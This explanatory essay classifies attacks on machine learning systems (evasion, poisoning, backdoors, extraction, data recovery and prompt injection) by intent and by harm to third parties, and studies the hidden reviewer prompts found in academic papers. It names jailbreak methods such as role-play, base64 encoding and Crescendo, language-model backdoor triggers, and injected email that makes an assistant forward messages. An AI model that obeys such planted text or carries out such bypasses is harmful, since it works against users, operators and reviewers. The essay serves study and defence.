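# Classifying attacks on machine learning systems by intent and by harm to third parties

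## What is an attack on a machine learning system, and whom can it affect?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To make a conventional program recognise stop signs, a programmer writes rules for what a stop sign looks like. A machine learning developer instead collects many photographs, each labelled with the right answer, and runs a training algorithm on them. This produces a model, a mathematical function with anywhere from a few to many billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. An attack on a machine learning system is a deliberate attempt to make it behave against the wishes of whoever runs it by exploiting its dependence on data. Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies these attacks and the defences against them.

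During training, the algorithm runs an example through the model, compares the output with the right answer and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this with the next example. Training begins in much the same way for the language models behind chatbots, with the next piece of text in a document as the right answer. Their developers then train them further on sample conversations and human ratings, partly so that they refuse harmful requests. After training a model, developers deploy it, and it computes an output for each new input people send.

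Attackers can exploit both training and deployment. During training, the algorithm learns whatever regularities the data contain, including any that somebody planted, and developers who gather text and images from across the web cannot inspect every item. During deployment, the model responds to statistical features of the input that may mean nothing to a person, so a seemingly trivial change can alter the output. Cryptographers can prove some of their algorithms secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that no such proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms, and that developers adopt most defences because they appear to work.

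The taxonomy of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the United States standards agency, is the usual reference for the names of attacks. It separates predictive systems, which sort or score things, from generative ones, which produce text or images. Within each group, it divides attacks by stage (training or deployment) and technique, and records what access and knowledge the attacker needs and which property of the system the attacker wants to violate. It does not cover ordinary break-ins, such as an attack on the server that hosts a model, which older security taxonomies cover.

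NIST (2026) released a draft revision of the 2025 edition on 9 November 2026. The draft concentrates on agents, which are systems that use a model to plan and carry out actions with tools such as a web browser, and it adds a separate index of attacks on them. The 2025 edition gave agents only a short section and described security research on them as early-stage. The draft is open for comment until 18 December 2026, so the 2025 edition is still the latest finished version.

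### The three parties

Every attack involves an operator, the person or body that runs the targeted system, such as a bank that screens payments with a model or a company that offers a chatbot. The attacker is whoever deliberately makes the system behave against the operator's wishes. The term is neutral and can apply to a criminal or to a researcher who tests a system without the operator's consent.

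Anyone the attack affects other than the attacker and the operator is a third party, or bystander. Third parties include people who have never heard of the system, such as a pedestrian near a self-driving car. They also include the system's ordinary users, who are easy to overlook because they seem to belong with the operator. If an attack makes a bank's model block a customer's legitimate payment, that customer is a third party because they neither ran the model nor attacked it.

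### Deceiving a finished model

An adversarial input is an input that someone has altered to make a trained model give the wrong output. NIST calls this technique evasion. In the classic version, the attacker looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the model label it differently, while a human viewer still sees the original object. Researchers had demonstrated evasion against spam filters by 2004. In 2013, two groups independently found an efficient method that uses the model's gradients, which also guide training, to identify which changes to the input shift the output fastest.

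The best-known physical demonstration is a toy turtle that Anish Athalye and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed in 2017 with a subtly altered surface pattern. A widely used image classifier labelled it a rifle from most of the angles at which they photographed it. Many earlier adversarial images had stopped working once the camera moved. The team used a method called expectation over transformation, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as building real-world changes such as angle and viewpoint into the search, so that the attacker optimises the pattern for a range of views instead of a single picture. The result concerned only one classifier, whose parameters the team had in full, but it showed that an altered pattern can still fool a classifier when it is on a solid object that people can pick up and turn around.

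The attacker needs control over the model's input. Researchers have carried out attacks with as little as a sticker on a road sign or a printed pair of spectacle frames. Full knowledge of the model (a "white-box" attack) makes it easier to find an input that deceives it. Without that knowledge (a "black-box" attack), the attacker can send the model trial inputs and observe its answers, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 inputs. The attacker can also develop the deceptive input on a substitute model and then use it on the target, which often works because different models tend to draw similar boundaries between categories. The altered input takes effect as soon as the model processes it and leaves the model itself unchanged.

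Attackers outside the laboratory often use cruder methods than researchers do. In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me, which several American states used to check claims for unemployment benefits, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks. The methods included masks, deepfakes, and images or videos of other people. One team of researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using any optimisation. Such errors can also harm people other than the system's operator. If a car's software mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the mistake endangers the passengers and everyone else at the junction.

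### Tampering with training

Poisoning means tampering with training data so that the finished model misbehaves. The attacker needs to insert or change some of the examples, though some versions instead alter the parameters or the training code. Controlling the web pages from which developers collect data can be enough. Publishers of large image datasets often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the images, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the content there.

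The damage appears only after the model has learned from the bad data, which may be long after the tampering. The delay is short for systems that keep learning while in use. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and updated it from its conversations with users. Users poisoned it in less than a day, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through.

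Some poisoning degrades a model's performance overall, and some changes its output only for chosen cases. In an early experiment, researchers trained a spam filter on spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail as well. An operator can usually spot this loss in routine accuracy figures, but by then users may have missed messages. Poisoning aimed at chosen cases is harder to notice. Researchers have built attacks that affect only one subpopulation, defined by a few shared features, and these need few poisoned examples when the group is small.

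A backdoor is a hidden rule in a model that makes it misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears. Attackers commonly plant one by poisoning the training data. Gu and colleagues published the first such attack, BadNets, in 2017. They added a small patch to some of the training images and relabeled those images as a category of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that category. Later experiments used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase that makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

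An attacker who plants a backdoor this way needs access at both stages, first to influence training and later to present the trigger to the model. This is easier for someone who supplies a ready-made model, because many developers build on models from other organisations. Until the trigger appears, the model can pass ordinary tests, because the test data do not contain it. Some backdoors have also survived when developers trained the model further for their own purposes or for safety. An operator may therefore unknowingly run a backdoored model for years without harm to anyone.

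### Copying a model and recovering its data

Other attacks take something from the system without changing how it behaves towards anyone else. In model extraction, also known as distillation, the attacker copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Vassilev and colleagues define extraction somewhat differently, as recovering details of a model's architecture or parameters. Under either definition, the attacker usually needs only query access, the ability to send inputs and receive outputs, which any customer of an online model has.

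Tramèr and colleagues were the first to demonstrate model extraction, against several online prediction services. Recovering a model exactly is impossible, and even finding a functionally equivalent one generally takes a prohibitive amount of computation, so copies are in practice approximations. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless worked out previously unknown internal dimensions of commercial language models, and one layer of their parameters, from queries alone. Extraction directly harms the operator, or the developer who licenses the model to the operator. Third parties are harmed later, if at all. Extraction is often a step towards another attack; for example, an attacker with a close copy can use it to prepare adversarial inputs in private.

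Query access is also enough for many attacks that recover private training data, because models tend to memorise some of that data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tests whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Training lowers a model's error on its training examples, so in the simplest test, an unusually low error on a record suggests that the record was among them. If the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, a positive result alone reveals the person's diagnosis.

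Generative models can also reproduce the training data itself. Researchers gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, various opening phrases, then used a membership test to identify which of its continuations came from the training set. Such attacks have revealed email addresses at rates above 8 per cent for certain models, although the output sometimes attaches an address to the wrong person. The attacks work better the more the attacker already knows, and larger models are more likely to reproduce data exactly. The disclosure happens at deployment, but it exposes the people whose data was used in training, who may never have used the system.

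### Prompt injection

Operators usually steer a language model with written instructions, called the system prompt, which they place before the user's input. Prompt injection exploits the fact that the model receives both as one stream of text, with no separate channel to mark which parts are authoritative and which are only material to work on.

In direct prompt injection, or jailbreaking, a user's own prompt gets the model to ignore its operator's restrictions. NIST defines a jailbreak more narrowly, as a direct attack that gets round limits on outputs, while direct prompt injection also covers other aims, such as stealing the system prompt. The attacker needs only ordinary access, and the effect appears in the same conversation. One method, "Do Anything Now", asks the model to play a character without rules. Others put the request into base64 or a less common language, which the model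 can process but which its safety training may not have covered. The Crescendo attack proceeds over several harmless-looking turns. For certain models and sets of prompts, a few fixed queries, such as a request to repeat every sentence in the conversation, extracted more than 60 per cent of the system prompts.

In a jailbreak, the user gets what they asked for, so any victim other than the operator is someone outside the conversation, such as the target of a fraud that the output helps to commit. Many jailbreaks have no such victim.

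In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that a model will read on someone else's behalf. The attacker needs to control only that resource, and doesn't need access to the model or contact with the user. The instructions take effect when the system retrieves them, which may be some time after they were planted. In proof-of-concept attacks, researchers got a model inside an email program to forward messages to an inbox of their choosing. They also described an email that would tell the model to send copies of that email to everyone in the user's address book. Attacks on agents can do more harm, because planted text can lead to actions as well as misleading answers.

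Vassilev and colleagues observe that the person harmed is often the model's primary user. They call whoever plants the text a "third party" because that person is outside the exchange between user and system. In the terms set out above, whoever plants the text is the attacker, and the user is a bystander.

### Who is usually hurt

The table gives the usual pattern, from which particular attacks depart.

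| Technique | What the operator loses | Third parties usually hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | Correct decisions | People who depend on the decision, such as road users |
| Poisoning | A reliable model, the cost of retraining | Users, or one group among them |
| Backdoor | Control whenever the trigger appears | Often nobody until then; afterwards, people who depend on the output |
| Model extraction | Trade secrets, income | Usually nobody directly |
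| Recovery of training data | Confidentiality, trust | People whose data the model memorised |
| Direct prompt injection | Control over outputs, the system prompt | People outside the conversation, if anyone |
| Indirect prompt injection | Control over the system's actions | The user, sometimes the user's contacts |

The right-hand column is qualified with "usually" because the technique alone doesn't determine why someone carries out an attack or whom it harms. It determines only how the attack works, what access it takes and when to expect the effect. A team that puts stickers on a stop sign at a closed test track uses the same technique as someone who puts them on a sign at a public crossroads. Programmers have released poisoning tools so that artists can protect their work from unwanted use as training data, but someone who simply wants to damage an image model could use the same tools.

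## What does a classification by intent record?

"Intent" can refer to several facts about an attacker, including the objective and the motive. Suppose someone puts stickers on a stop sign at a public crossroads, and the software in passing cars reads it as a speed limit sign. The objective is the change in the system's behaviour that the attacker designed the stickers to produce, here a misread sign. The motive is the reason for wanting that change, which might be to embarrass a carmaker, protest against self-driving cars, cause an accident or collect results for a paper.

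The mental state, which lawyers call mens rea, is the attacker's attitude to a particular consequence, such as a car crash. Someone who wants a crash acts with purpose. Someone who has another aim but is practically certain that a crash will result acts with knowledge. A reckless person sees a serious risk and takes it anyway, and a negligent one overlooks a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Criminal statutes, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main United States federal law against hacking, usually specify which of these mental states an offence requires.

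An attacker's motive does not determine their mental state. A researcher who wants safer cars may be reckless about the traffic at the crossroads, and a thief who tricks a payment system may take care that no customer loses money. An engineer can often work out the objective from the stickers and the model alone, but establishing a motive or a mental state requires evidence about the person. This may be why most technical taxonomies classify attacks by objective, even where they use words such as "goal" and "intention".

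### Taxonomies of objectives

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, sorted attacks along three axes, expanding a scheme they had published in 2006. They had in mind classifiers, such as spam filters, that separate harmful inputs from harmless ones.

The influence axis describes what the attacker can do. A "causative" attack alters the training data, and an "exploratory" attack exploits a model's errors without affecting its training. The security violation axis describes the kind of error. In an integrity attack the filter lets harmful inputs through, and in an availability attack it usually blocks legitimate ones. On the specificity axis, a targeted attack concerns one particular input, and an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class of them. Two options on each of three axes give eight classes, although Barreno and colleagues regard each axis,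 specificity above all, as a spectrum. Their spam examples below cover each combination of influence and security violation, with a targeted and an indiscriminate version of each.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Train the filter to miss a coming spam message | Train the filter to block legitimate mail |
| Exploratory | Disguise spam so that the existing filter misses it | Flood an inbox with unwanted replies |

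For example, a spammer who wants to advertise watches could first send harmless mail that contains the same words as the advertisement in a different order. A filter that only counts words scores the two messages identically, so after retraining on the harmless mail it may let the advertisement through. The attack is targeted if the spammer needs to deliver one particular message, and indiscriminate if any of many variants would be enough.

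Barreno and colleagues describe specificity as "how specific the attacker's intention is", but the axis measures how many inputs the attacker wants the system to get wrong. They discuss motivation separately, in the threat model, a profile of the attacker. Their examples are a virus author who wants to take over a protected system and a merchant who wants a security filter to block visitors to a competitor's web store. They express these incentives as a cost function, which assigns a number to every possible label for every input. For simplicity, they assume that whatever harms the defender benefits the attacker to a similar degree. The function records how much the attacker gains from each error but not why, so a rival merchant and an activist boycotting the store could have identical cost functions.

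In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues likewise define attackers' goals by their effect on the system. In a slide presentation, Vassilev described an availability breakdown as disrupting timely and reliable access to the model, an integrity violation as causing incorrect output, and a privacy compromise as learning about the training data. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which the attacker gets round restrictions on what the model may do.

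The two taxonomies draw the boundary between "integrity" and "availability" attacks differently. If an attacker poisons a spam filter so that it blocks one particular legitimate message, Barreno and colleagues call this an availability attack because the filter rejects something legitimate. Vassilev and colleagues list targeted poisoning under integrity. Counts of availability attacks from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies used the same definition.

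An attack's technique does not determine its objective either, since the NIST index lists prompt injection under all four objectives. Misuse, the objective that sounds most like a motive, covers anyone who gets past a restriction, whatever their reason. A novelist who wants a convincing villain and a fraudster who wants a phishing email may use the same jailbreak and commit the same violation.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks as formulas

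For adversarial inputs, researchers write the objective as an optimisation problem. Jha, in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Attacks, Defenses, and Open Challenges*, gives the standard forms. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer:

$$\min_{\eta}\ \|\eta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_\theta(x+\eta)_t \ \ge\ \max_{j\neq t} f_\theta(x+\eta)_j + \kappa$$

Here *x* is the original input, such as a photograph of a stop sign stored as a list of pixel values. The perturbation *η* is the list of changes the attacker adds to those values, so *x* + *η* is the altered photograph. The model is *f*, and its parameters are *θ*. The model gives each category a score, and the subscript shows which category the score is for. The attacker wants category *t*, such as "speed limit", and *j* runs over all the others. The margin *κ* is the amount by which the score for *t* must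 exceed the highest other score.

‖*η*‖ₚ is the size of the perturbation, and *p* determines how to measure it. With *p* = 2, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and with *p* = ∞, it is the largest change to any single pixel. The whole formula describes a search for the smallest change that makes the model prefer "speed limit" to every other category by at least *κ*.

In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do:

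$$\max_{\eta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\eta),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\eta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

The new symbols are *y*, the correct label; ℒ, the loss function, which measures the model's error; and *ε*, the largest perturbation the attacker allows. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, and the attacker adjusts the input to raise it. The attack can fail because even the largest error possible within a small *ε* may not be enough to change the model's predicted label.

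In these formulas, "targeted" refers to the choice of wrong answer, whereas in the taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues it refers to the choice of inputs. Both formulas concern a single input *x*, so both describe attacks that would fall at the targeted end of that taxonomy's specificity axis.

All the symbols stand for the input, the model, the answers or the size of the change, and none represents a motive. The objective enters through *t* in the targeted formula and through the loss in the untargeted one. A carmaker's test engineer and a saboteur who choose the same sign, target category and settings are solving the same problem, and may well arrive at the same stickers. A very small perturbation is weak evidence of bad faith because, although it helps a saboteur escape notice, it is also standard in laboratory versions of the attack.

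### Intentional and unintentional failures

Another way to classify by intent is to separate attacks from accidents. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), written for Microsoft's engineers and for lawyers and policymakers, lists eleven intentional failures and six unintentional ones. In an intentional failure, an active adversary tries to subvert the system. In an unintentional one, the system produces a formally correct but unsafe outcome. The intentional failures include poisoning, model stealing and backdoors. The unintentional failures include systems that exploit a badly specified reward and systems that nobody tested under realistic conditions.

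"Intentional" here means only that the attacker's purpose was to cause the failure. The table of attacks, headed "Intentionally Motivated Failures", gives each attack, a short description, and whether it violates traditional ideas of access and authorisation, but not the attacker's motive. Seven of the eleven attacks do not violate those ideas, because the attacker sends queries or data just as a legitimate user would.

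Similar errors can appear in both lists. The intentional failures include one in which somebody adds noise to an X-ray, which changes the model's finding from normal to abnormal. The unintentional failures include "common corruption", in which a model fails on images that are tilted, zoomed or noisy. A radiologist who receives a false finding on a noisy scan may be unable to tell which occurred. To classify the failure, somebody has to find out where the noise came from and, if a person added it, whether that person wanted the error.

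For many purposes, engineers don't need to know whether someone intended to cause a failure. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find their weaknesses, records its work. The team notes the system, the actor it is imitating, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. The framework "does not assume adversarial intent", so the actor may be a scammer or an ordinary chatbot user who runs into the failure by accident.

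*Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) leaves the attacker's intent out of its definition of an attack, because motive "can often be ambiguous". It defines an adversarial attack as any input that may lead to output that the developer of the model or the surrounding system did not intend. The adversary may therefore be a criminal, a curious user, someone who triggers the output by accident or a bot. This definition works well for a developer who has to block bad outputs whoever triggers them, but it is of little use for assigning blame because it counts people as attackers even when they had no idea that anything was wrong.

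### How databases code intent

People who collect cases of harm from AI cannot easily leave out intent, because governments and companies want to know how much of the harm is deliberate. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathers 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks and codes each for intent. Its entries describe risks, not events. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines an intentional risk as one due to an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and an unintentional risk as one due to an unexpected outcome. "Other" covers descriptions that leave the intent unclear.

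A definition based on expectation is broader than one based on purpose. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes software that Starbucks introduced to fit staff shifts to predicted customer numbers, which left workers with irregular hours and unstable incomes. Hoffmann counts the harm as unintentional because the company probably did not introduce the software to cause hardship. Under the MIT wording, the same harm would be intentional if managers had foreseen the irregular hours and accepted them to lower costs. In legal terms, Hoffmann's category requires purpose, whereas knowledge may be enough for MIT's.

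Hoffmann acknowledges that intentionality is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard between the extremes. A coder would need to know how the developer and operator made their decisions to place a case on that spectrum, and outsiders rarely do. Hoffmann therefore treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures such as errors and bias. In another 48, somebody had apparently meant harm, but the reports did not show whether a user had misused an ordinary model or a developer had built one to cause harm.

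Hoffmann divides intentional harm into harmful design, misuse and "attacks on AI systems". Yet most recorded attacks took place in experiments and hurt nobody. Security researchers found, for example, that they could make a Tesla on autopilot veer towards oncoming traffic. They intended the error, but "intentional harm" does not describe what they did.

Hoffmann's sample came from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of press and other reports. Several groups have classified its incidents using their own schemes. In *CSETv0*, an early scheme in which two annotators classified each incident independently, 72 incidents count as accidents, 4 as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear. Under the MIT definitions, the database lists 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional, and 12 as other. The intentional share is 4 per cent under *CSETv0* and 42 per cent under the MIT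 definitions.

Part of the gap may be real. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the proportion of intentionally caused incidents has risen each year, and that fraud and scams made up a growing share of incidents between 2021 and 2025. A scammer who clones a voice clearly means to deceive, but is usually using AI against a person rather than attacking an AI system. Changes in press coverage may also have contributed, since Hoffmann notes that the database overrepresents incidents that attract attention.

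The fall in undecided cases, from 24 per cent to about 1 per cent, is harder to attribute to better evidence. The share depends heavily on how coders label a case when the report doesn't mention intent. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, instructs coders to support every label with a verbatim passage and to use "unknown" where there is none. Under Hoffmann's default, coders can label the same case "unintentional". A reader who sees only the totals cannot tell whether coders found that nobody meant harm or simply lacked information.

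Published measures of agreement between coders give limited reassurance. Researchers usually report a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Correcting for chance matters when one label is much more common than the others. Two people who assigned labels at random in the proportions of the early CSET scheme would agree on about 58 per cent of incidents, so an agreement rate of 80 per cent would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.53.

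In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), human raters matched incidents to monitoring questions and did not judge intent. The average kappas between them were 0.56 for injuries involving self-driving vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots. A language model agreed with the raters slightly better than they agreed with each other, at 0.69 and 0.81, but with so few raters this was only a rough check. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders independently labelled 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed, so the study treats findings based on the failure codes as provisional. Intent is probably no easier to judge than how a system failed, because a news report is more likely to describe what the system did than what somebody was thinking.

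A language model also assigns the codes in the MIT tracker. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, the model's codes match the consensus of human experts about as closely as two experts' codes match each other. But even perfect agreement would not make the codes correct, because if a journalist guesses at a motive, every coder who reads the article may repeat the guess.

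### Hidden instructions in academic papers

In peer review, people with different motives have used the same technique on the same kind of document. In July 2025, instructions to AI reviewers came to light in 18 manuscripts on a preprint website, where researchers post papers before publication. According to a news report quoted in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* (Schneier, 2025), most were one to three sentences long, with wording such as "give a positive review only". The manuscripts' authors hid them from human readers with white text or tiny type. The technique is indirect prompt injection, and a reviewer who gives such a paper to a chatbot is a third party.

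The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) responded with a rule about intent. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the organisers called such prompts an attempt to subvert peer review. They said the ban on AI-written reviews did not excuse the prompts, just as an author who offers a bribe is guilty of misconduct even though the reviewer is not supposed to take it. But they accepted hidden prompts meant to detect reviewers who use language models.

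The following year the organisers used such prompts themselves. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. ICML 2026 assigned each reviewer to one of two policies, one of which banned any use of language models. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said they would accept either policy. The organisers compiled 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the paper's file telling a language model to include both in its review. The chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80 per cent of the time.

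The organisers found both phrases in 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. A person checked each case. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were "reciprocal" reviewers, whose own submissions depended on their reviewing, and ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2 per cent of all submissions. The chairs estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. They conceded that the trap was easy to avoid and probably caught only the most careless offenders, who had copied a model's output directly into the review.

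Under the standard taxonomies, the authors and the organisers did much the same thing. Both left the model's training alone, planted text for it to read, and changed its output, which is an integrity violation. A more specific description of their objectives distinguishes them, because the authors sought a favourable verdict and the organisers sought two identifying phrases. The organisers wanted to enforce a rule, but the authors' motives are disputed. *AI Manipulation of the Peer Review Process* records that some academics saw plain misconduct for personal gain, while others saw both a trap for reviewers who relied on AI and a protest against them. One author planned to withdraw the affected paper, and another defended the hidden prompt as a legitimate test of reviewers.

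What a person knew is separate from their motive. Philosophy News quotes an author whose paper a conference had rejected because of a hidden prompt. The author had planted the prompt on purpose, but did not know until the rejection arrived that the organisers would regard it as misconduct. The conference's policies did not explicitly forbid such prompts. The author's ignorance bears on how much blame they deserve, but it does not change their motive for planting the prompt.

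### What evidence can reveal a motive?

Concealment shows that someone wanted the text to escape notice, but not whether that person was cheating or checking for misconduct. Some critics took the authors' effort to hide their text as proof of malice, but the organisers hid their text too, because a visible trap would catch nobody.

Comparing the objective with the motive the person claims is more informative. If an author says that "give a positive review only" was a test for machine-written reviews, the prompt was poorly designed for it. Human reviewers also write positive reviews, so praise does not identify a machine, and the author benefits from every reviewer who fails the test. A prompt asking for two random phrases in the review would identify a machine almost with certainty without improving the paper's chances. This mismatch makes the author's claim less credible but does not refute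 it, since an honest person can improvise a bad test.

The distribution of hidden prompts across papers can reveal who planted them, which is often the first step towards finding a motive. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, hid prompts in its 2026 submissions. The computer scientist Sören Auer found one in a paper he was reviewing and initially rejected the paper. With only that paper to go on, he had reasonably but wrongly assumed that its authors were cheating. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden prompts in a second paper and reading a discussion among other researchers, as The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) recounts. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same prompt in all four of her assigned papers and in the organisers' copy of her own paper.

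Records made before the event are stronger evidence of intent than explanations given afterwards, because someone who has been caught has an obvious reason to claim falsely that they were running a test. ICML had announced its position on detection prompts in 2025, its 2026 reviewers had accepted their policy in advance, and the watermarks were publicly known for almost all of the review period. An author who had told the organisers about a planned test, or had written down how to score it, would have comparable evidence.

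ICML's organisers avoided having to judge intent when they punished reviewers. ICML's *LLM Policy* treats any attempt to depart from the assigned policy as a breach of academic integrity, and Agarwal and colleagues stated that they were making no judgement about the reviewers' intentions. The organisers had to establish only that a reviewer had agreed not to use a language model and had then used one. The 2025 rule on hidden prompts refers to intent, but organisers can apply it by checking whether the prompt asks for praise. They then substitute the prompt's objective for the author's motive, so an author who sincerely wanted to expose lazy reviewers would receive the same penalty as one who wanted an undeserved acceptance.

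## How is harm to third parties measured?

Researchers who study poisoning count the extra errors a model makes after an attack, which is precise but requires a test set with known answers. Security teams use severity scores to decide which flaws to fix first. These scores rate how bad the consequences of a flaw could be, and they can cover any system but depend on somebody's judgement. Neither method was designed mainly to measure harm to third parties, and both leave some of it out.

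### Target damage and collateral damage

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied attackers who try to ruin a model's performance for one group and leave it unchanged for everyone else. The attacker picks the group with a filter function, *F*, which equals 1 for inputs from the group and 0 for all others. Two formulas then measure the result:

$$\text{Target damage} = \Pr\big[h(x)\neq y \;\big|\; F(x)=1\big] - \Pr\big[g(x)\neq y \;\big|\; F(x)=1\big]$$

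$$\text{Collateral damage} = \Pr\big[h(x)\neq y \;\big|\; F(x)=0\big] - \Pr\big[g(x)\neq y \;\big|\; F(x)=0\big]$$

The clean model, *g*, is trained on the original data, and the poisoned model, *h*, is trained on the same data plus the attacker's examples. The input is *x* and its correct label is *y*. Pr stands for probability, here the share of inputs that a model gets wrong, and the condition after the vertical bar restricts that share to inputs inside the group or outside it. Target damage is the rise in the error rate inside the group, and collateral damage is the rise outside it.

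Suppose a bank's payment model serves 10,000 customers, 200 of whom live in a district targeted by an attacker. The clean model is right for 90 per cent of customers both in the district and elsewhere. The poisoned model is right for 20 per cent of customers in the district and 89.5 per cent of the rest.

| | Customers | Correct before | Correct after | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen district | 200 | 180 | 40 | 140 |
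| Everyone else | 9,800 | 8,820 | 8,771 | 49 |
| All customers | 10,000 | 9,000 | 8,811 | 189 |

Target damage is 70 percentage points and collateral damage is 0.5. Overall accuracy falls only from 90 to 88.1 per cent, which an operator might attribute to ordinary variation. Even if the model were wrong about every customer in the district, that alone would lower overall accuracy by 1.8 points.

The name "collateral damage" can mislead because the measure leaves out people in the chosen group. The 200 customers are bystanders too, so everyone an attack hurts may be a bystander even when its collateral damage is zero. If the filter selects every input, nobody is outside the target group, and collateral damage is undefined however many people the attack hurts. Attackers have a selfish reason to keep collateral damage low, since a model that fails only a few people is less likely to attract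 attention.

In their experiments, Jagielski and colleagues assumed an attacker who cannot see the training data or the model's parameters but has similar data. The attacker copies examples from the chosen group, gives them a wrong label and adds them to the training set. The team chose groups either by recorded traits such as race and age or by clustering examples that a neural network represents similarly. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, adding 126 poisoned images to 25,000 clean ones raised the error rate in one cluster by about 74 percentage points. Across the five worst-hit clusters, target damage averaged 61.6 points and collateral damage 1.3 points.

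The smaller rise in error rate can mean more errors because it applies to many more images. The team had divided the data into 100 clusters, so an average cluster holds about 1 per cent of the images. Among 10,000 images, a rise of 61.6 points in a cluster of 100 means about 62 extra errors, while a rise of 1.3 points among the other 9,900 means about 129. Some of the 129 may only reflect normal differences between training runs. In a test on film reviews, one poisoned model did slightly better than the clean model on reviews outside the chosen groups.

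Some of the groups were demographic. One model used personal details to predict whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. Poisoning cut its accuracy from 91.4 to 76.7 per cent for Black women whose education ended with high school. Another model predicted gender from photographs of faces. Poisoning cut its accuracy from 100 to 60 per cent for Latino and Middle Eastern people in one age band, and by 15.2 percentage points for white people aged 30 to 45. This second model received only pixels, so it had learned to distinguish the groups without group labels.

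An attacker needs few poisoned examples to change a model's answers for a small group. Jagielski and colleagues proved this for learning algorithms that decide separately for each group, roughly by following the majority of its examples. If the smallest group supplies 100 of 100,000 training examples, fewer than 200 poisoned examples will probably be enough. Neural networks only partly work this way, and no group in the experiments fell to zero accuracy. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) raises a similar concern about languages. When a language has little text on the web, an attacker may find it easier to poison a large share of that text, which would put developers and users of non-English models at greater risk. This conjecture still needs testing.

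### Why "targeted" does not mean harmless to others

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, used a simpler measure of side effects, the performance drop ratio. It is the poisoned model's performance divided by the clean model's, so 1 means no loss. Because the ratio averages over everyone, it is about 0.98 in the bank example (88.1 divided by 90), which looks harmless even though the model now fails most customers in one district.

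Suciu and colleagues tested an attack called StingRay, which tries to get one chosen input misclassified. Against an image classifier, it succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts, using 16 poisoned images on average. The mean ratio of accuracy after poisoning to accuracy before was 0.97. The clean classifier was right about 78 per cent of the time, so accuracy fell by about 2.3 percentage points, or some 230 extra errors per 10,000 images. Suciu and colleagues traced the loss to other images that resembled the target and received the same wrong label. They expected more specific poison to reduce these side effects, but the attacker would need more of it.

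An attack on a single target can also harm many people. StingRay got malicious Android apps past a malware detector in half of all attempts, with a ratio of 0.99, which indicates almost no side effects. Yet everyone who installed one of those apps would be at risk.

"Indiscriminate" attacks, which aim to lower a model's overall accuracy, can be weak. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) added poisoned data equal to 3 per cent of the training set. Their best attack lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, by 5.54 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Adding images with wrong labels lowered it by 0.16 points. On handwritten digits, one older attack slightly increased a small network's accuracy.

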